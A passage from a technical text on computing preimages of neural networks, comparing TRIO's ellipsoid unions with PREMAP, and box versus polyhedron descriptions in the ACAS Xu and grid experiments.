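F(x) = min over r of [βr + φr(dr(x))].

The function dr(x) is a distance from a learned centre, stretched by different amounts in different directions. Each φr is an increasing function that starts at 0, and it can be a neural network. F(x) is at most g exactly when at least one term is at most g. Because φr is increasing, a term is at most g exactly when dr(x) is at most some radius, which the program finds by inverting φr once. The preimage of "at most g" is therefore a union of ellipsoids, with at most one ellipsoid per term.

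For example, with one input and F(x) = min(|x + 1|, |x − 2| + 0.5), F(x) ≤ 1 holds on two intervals, from −2 to 0 and from 1.5 to 2.5. Finding them needs no backward pass through the layers, and changing g changes only the radii.

The preimage is exact for F, but not necessarily for the function F was trained to approximate. If that function is an existing classifier's margin, the ellipsoids guarantee nothing about the classifier without a proved bound on the difference between F and the margin. If F provably never differs from the original function f by more than e, then F(x) ≤ g − e guarantees f(x) ≤ g, but the resulting precondition is smaller. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that a sufficiently large TRIO model can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to within e, but not that training will find such a model. In their construction, halving the error takes 2^d times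 as many ellipsoids for d inputs, or 32 times as many for five inputs.

In a test with two inputs, TRIO computed its preimage in 0.01 seconds. The area shared by this preimage and the true one was 96% of the area of their union. Björklund and colleagues' faster version of PREMAP took 228 seconds to cover 80% of the preimage of an ordinary network trained on the same function. But the two methods solve different problems, because PREMAP analyses an existing network, while TRIO requires replacing it.

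In a second test, the task was to feed as much renewable power as possible into an electricity grid without violating a security limit. With TRIO as the model of the limit, the best solutions averaged 109.5 megawatts, and all of them passed a simulation of the real grid. An exact optimiser working with a ReLU network found solutions averaging 113.5 megawatts, but several violated the real limit. Exact reasoning about a learned model can thus give a wrong answer about the real system.

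### Boxes or polyhedra as the answer

A box is easy to read because it gives one range for each input. Gopinath and colleagues computed boxes inside their proved ACAS Xu polyhedra and showed some to aviation experts, who confirmed that these boxes described valid and previously unknown properties of the network. In one box, the network advises "clear of conflict" for distances between 31,900 and 37,976 feet, with ranges for one angle and one speed and fixed values for the other two inputs. The polyhedron around such a box can have hundreds of inequalities, each involving all five inputs. For images, a person can view a box as two pictures, one with every pixel at its minimum and one with every pixel at its maximum.

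Readable boxes can be very small, though. Of the 20 ACAS Xu boxes in Gopinath and colleagues' appendix, 18 fix at least one input to a single value, so they have no volume in the five-dimensional input space. The ranges can't extend beyond the sampled inputs that follow the pattern, and those inputs often share an angle or speed.

Boxes also fit slanted boundaries poorly. In the small network, the box with x1 ≥ 1/2 leaves two triangles of class-1 inputs uncovered. Inside each triangle, m boxes can cover at most m/(m + 1) of the area. Three boxes, the original and one in each triangle, can therefore cover 90% of the exact preimage, and covering 99% takes 39 boxes. No finite number of boxes covers all of it, although three polyhedra describe it exactly.

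The gap widens with the number of inputs. For example, the region where all d inputs are at least 0 and their sum is at most 1 is a single polyhedron with d + 1 inequalities. The largest box inside it fills 50% of the region for two inputs, about 4% for five, and 0.04% for ten.

Like DPPre's grid, the regular grid of PreBoxes becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Five divisions per input give almost ten million cells for ten inputs and about 10⁵⁴⁸ for an image of 784 pixels. The number of edges that PreBoxes samples on each cell also grows exponentially, from 80 for five inputs to 5,120 for ten. Decision trees avoid the full grid by cutting only where the samples suggest a boundary, but every cut is parallel to an axis.

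Curved boundaries cause a similar problem. In the training experiments, the boxes fitted the violating states of the pole-balancing task poorly, and the certified set covered 45.0% of the safe states, compared with 45.9% for the gradient method. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* suggests replacing the boxes with zonotopes, rotated boxes or polyhedra, which would follow the boundary more closely but be harder to read.
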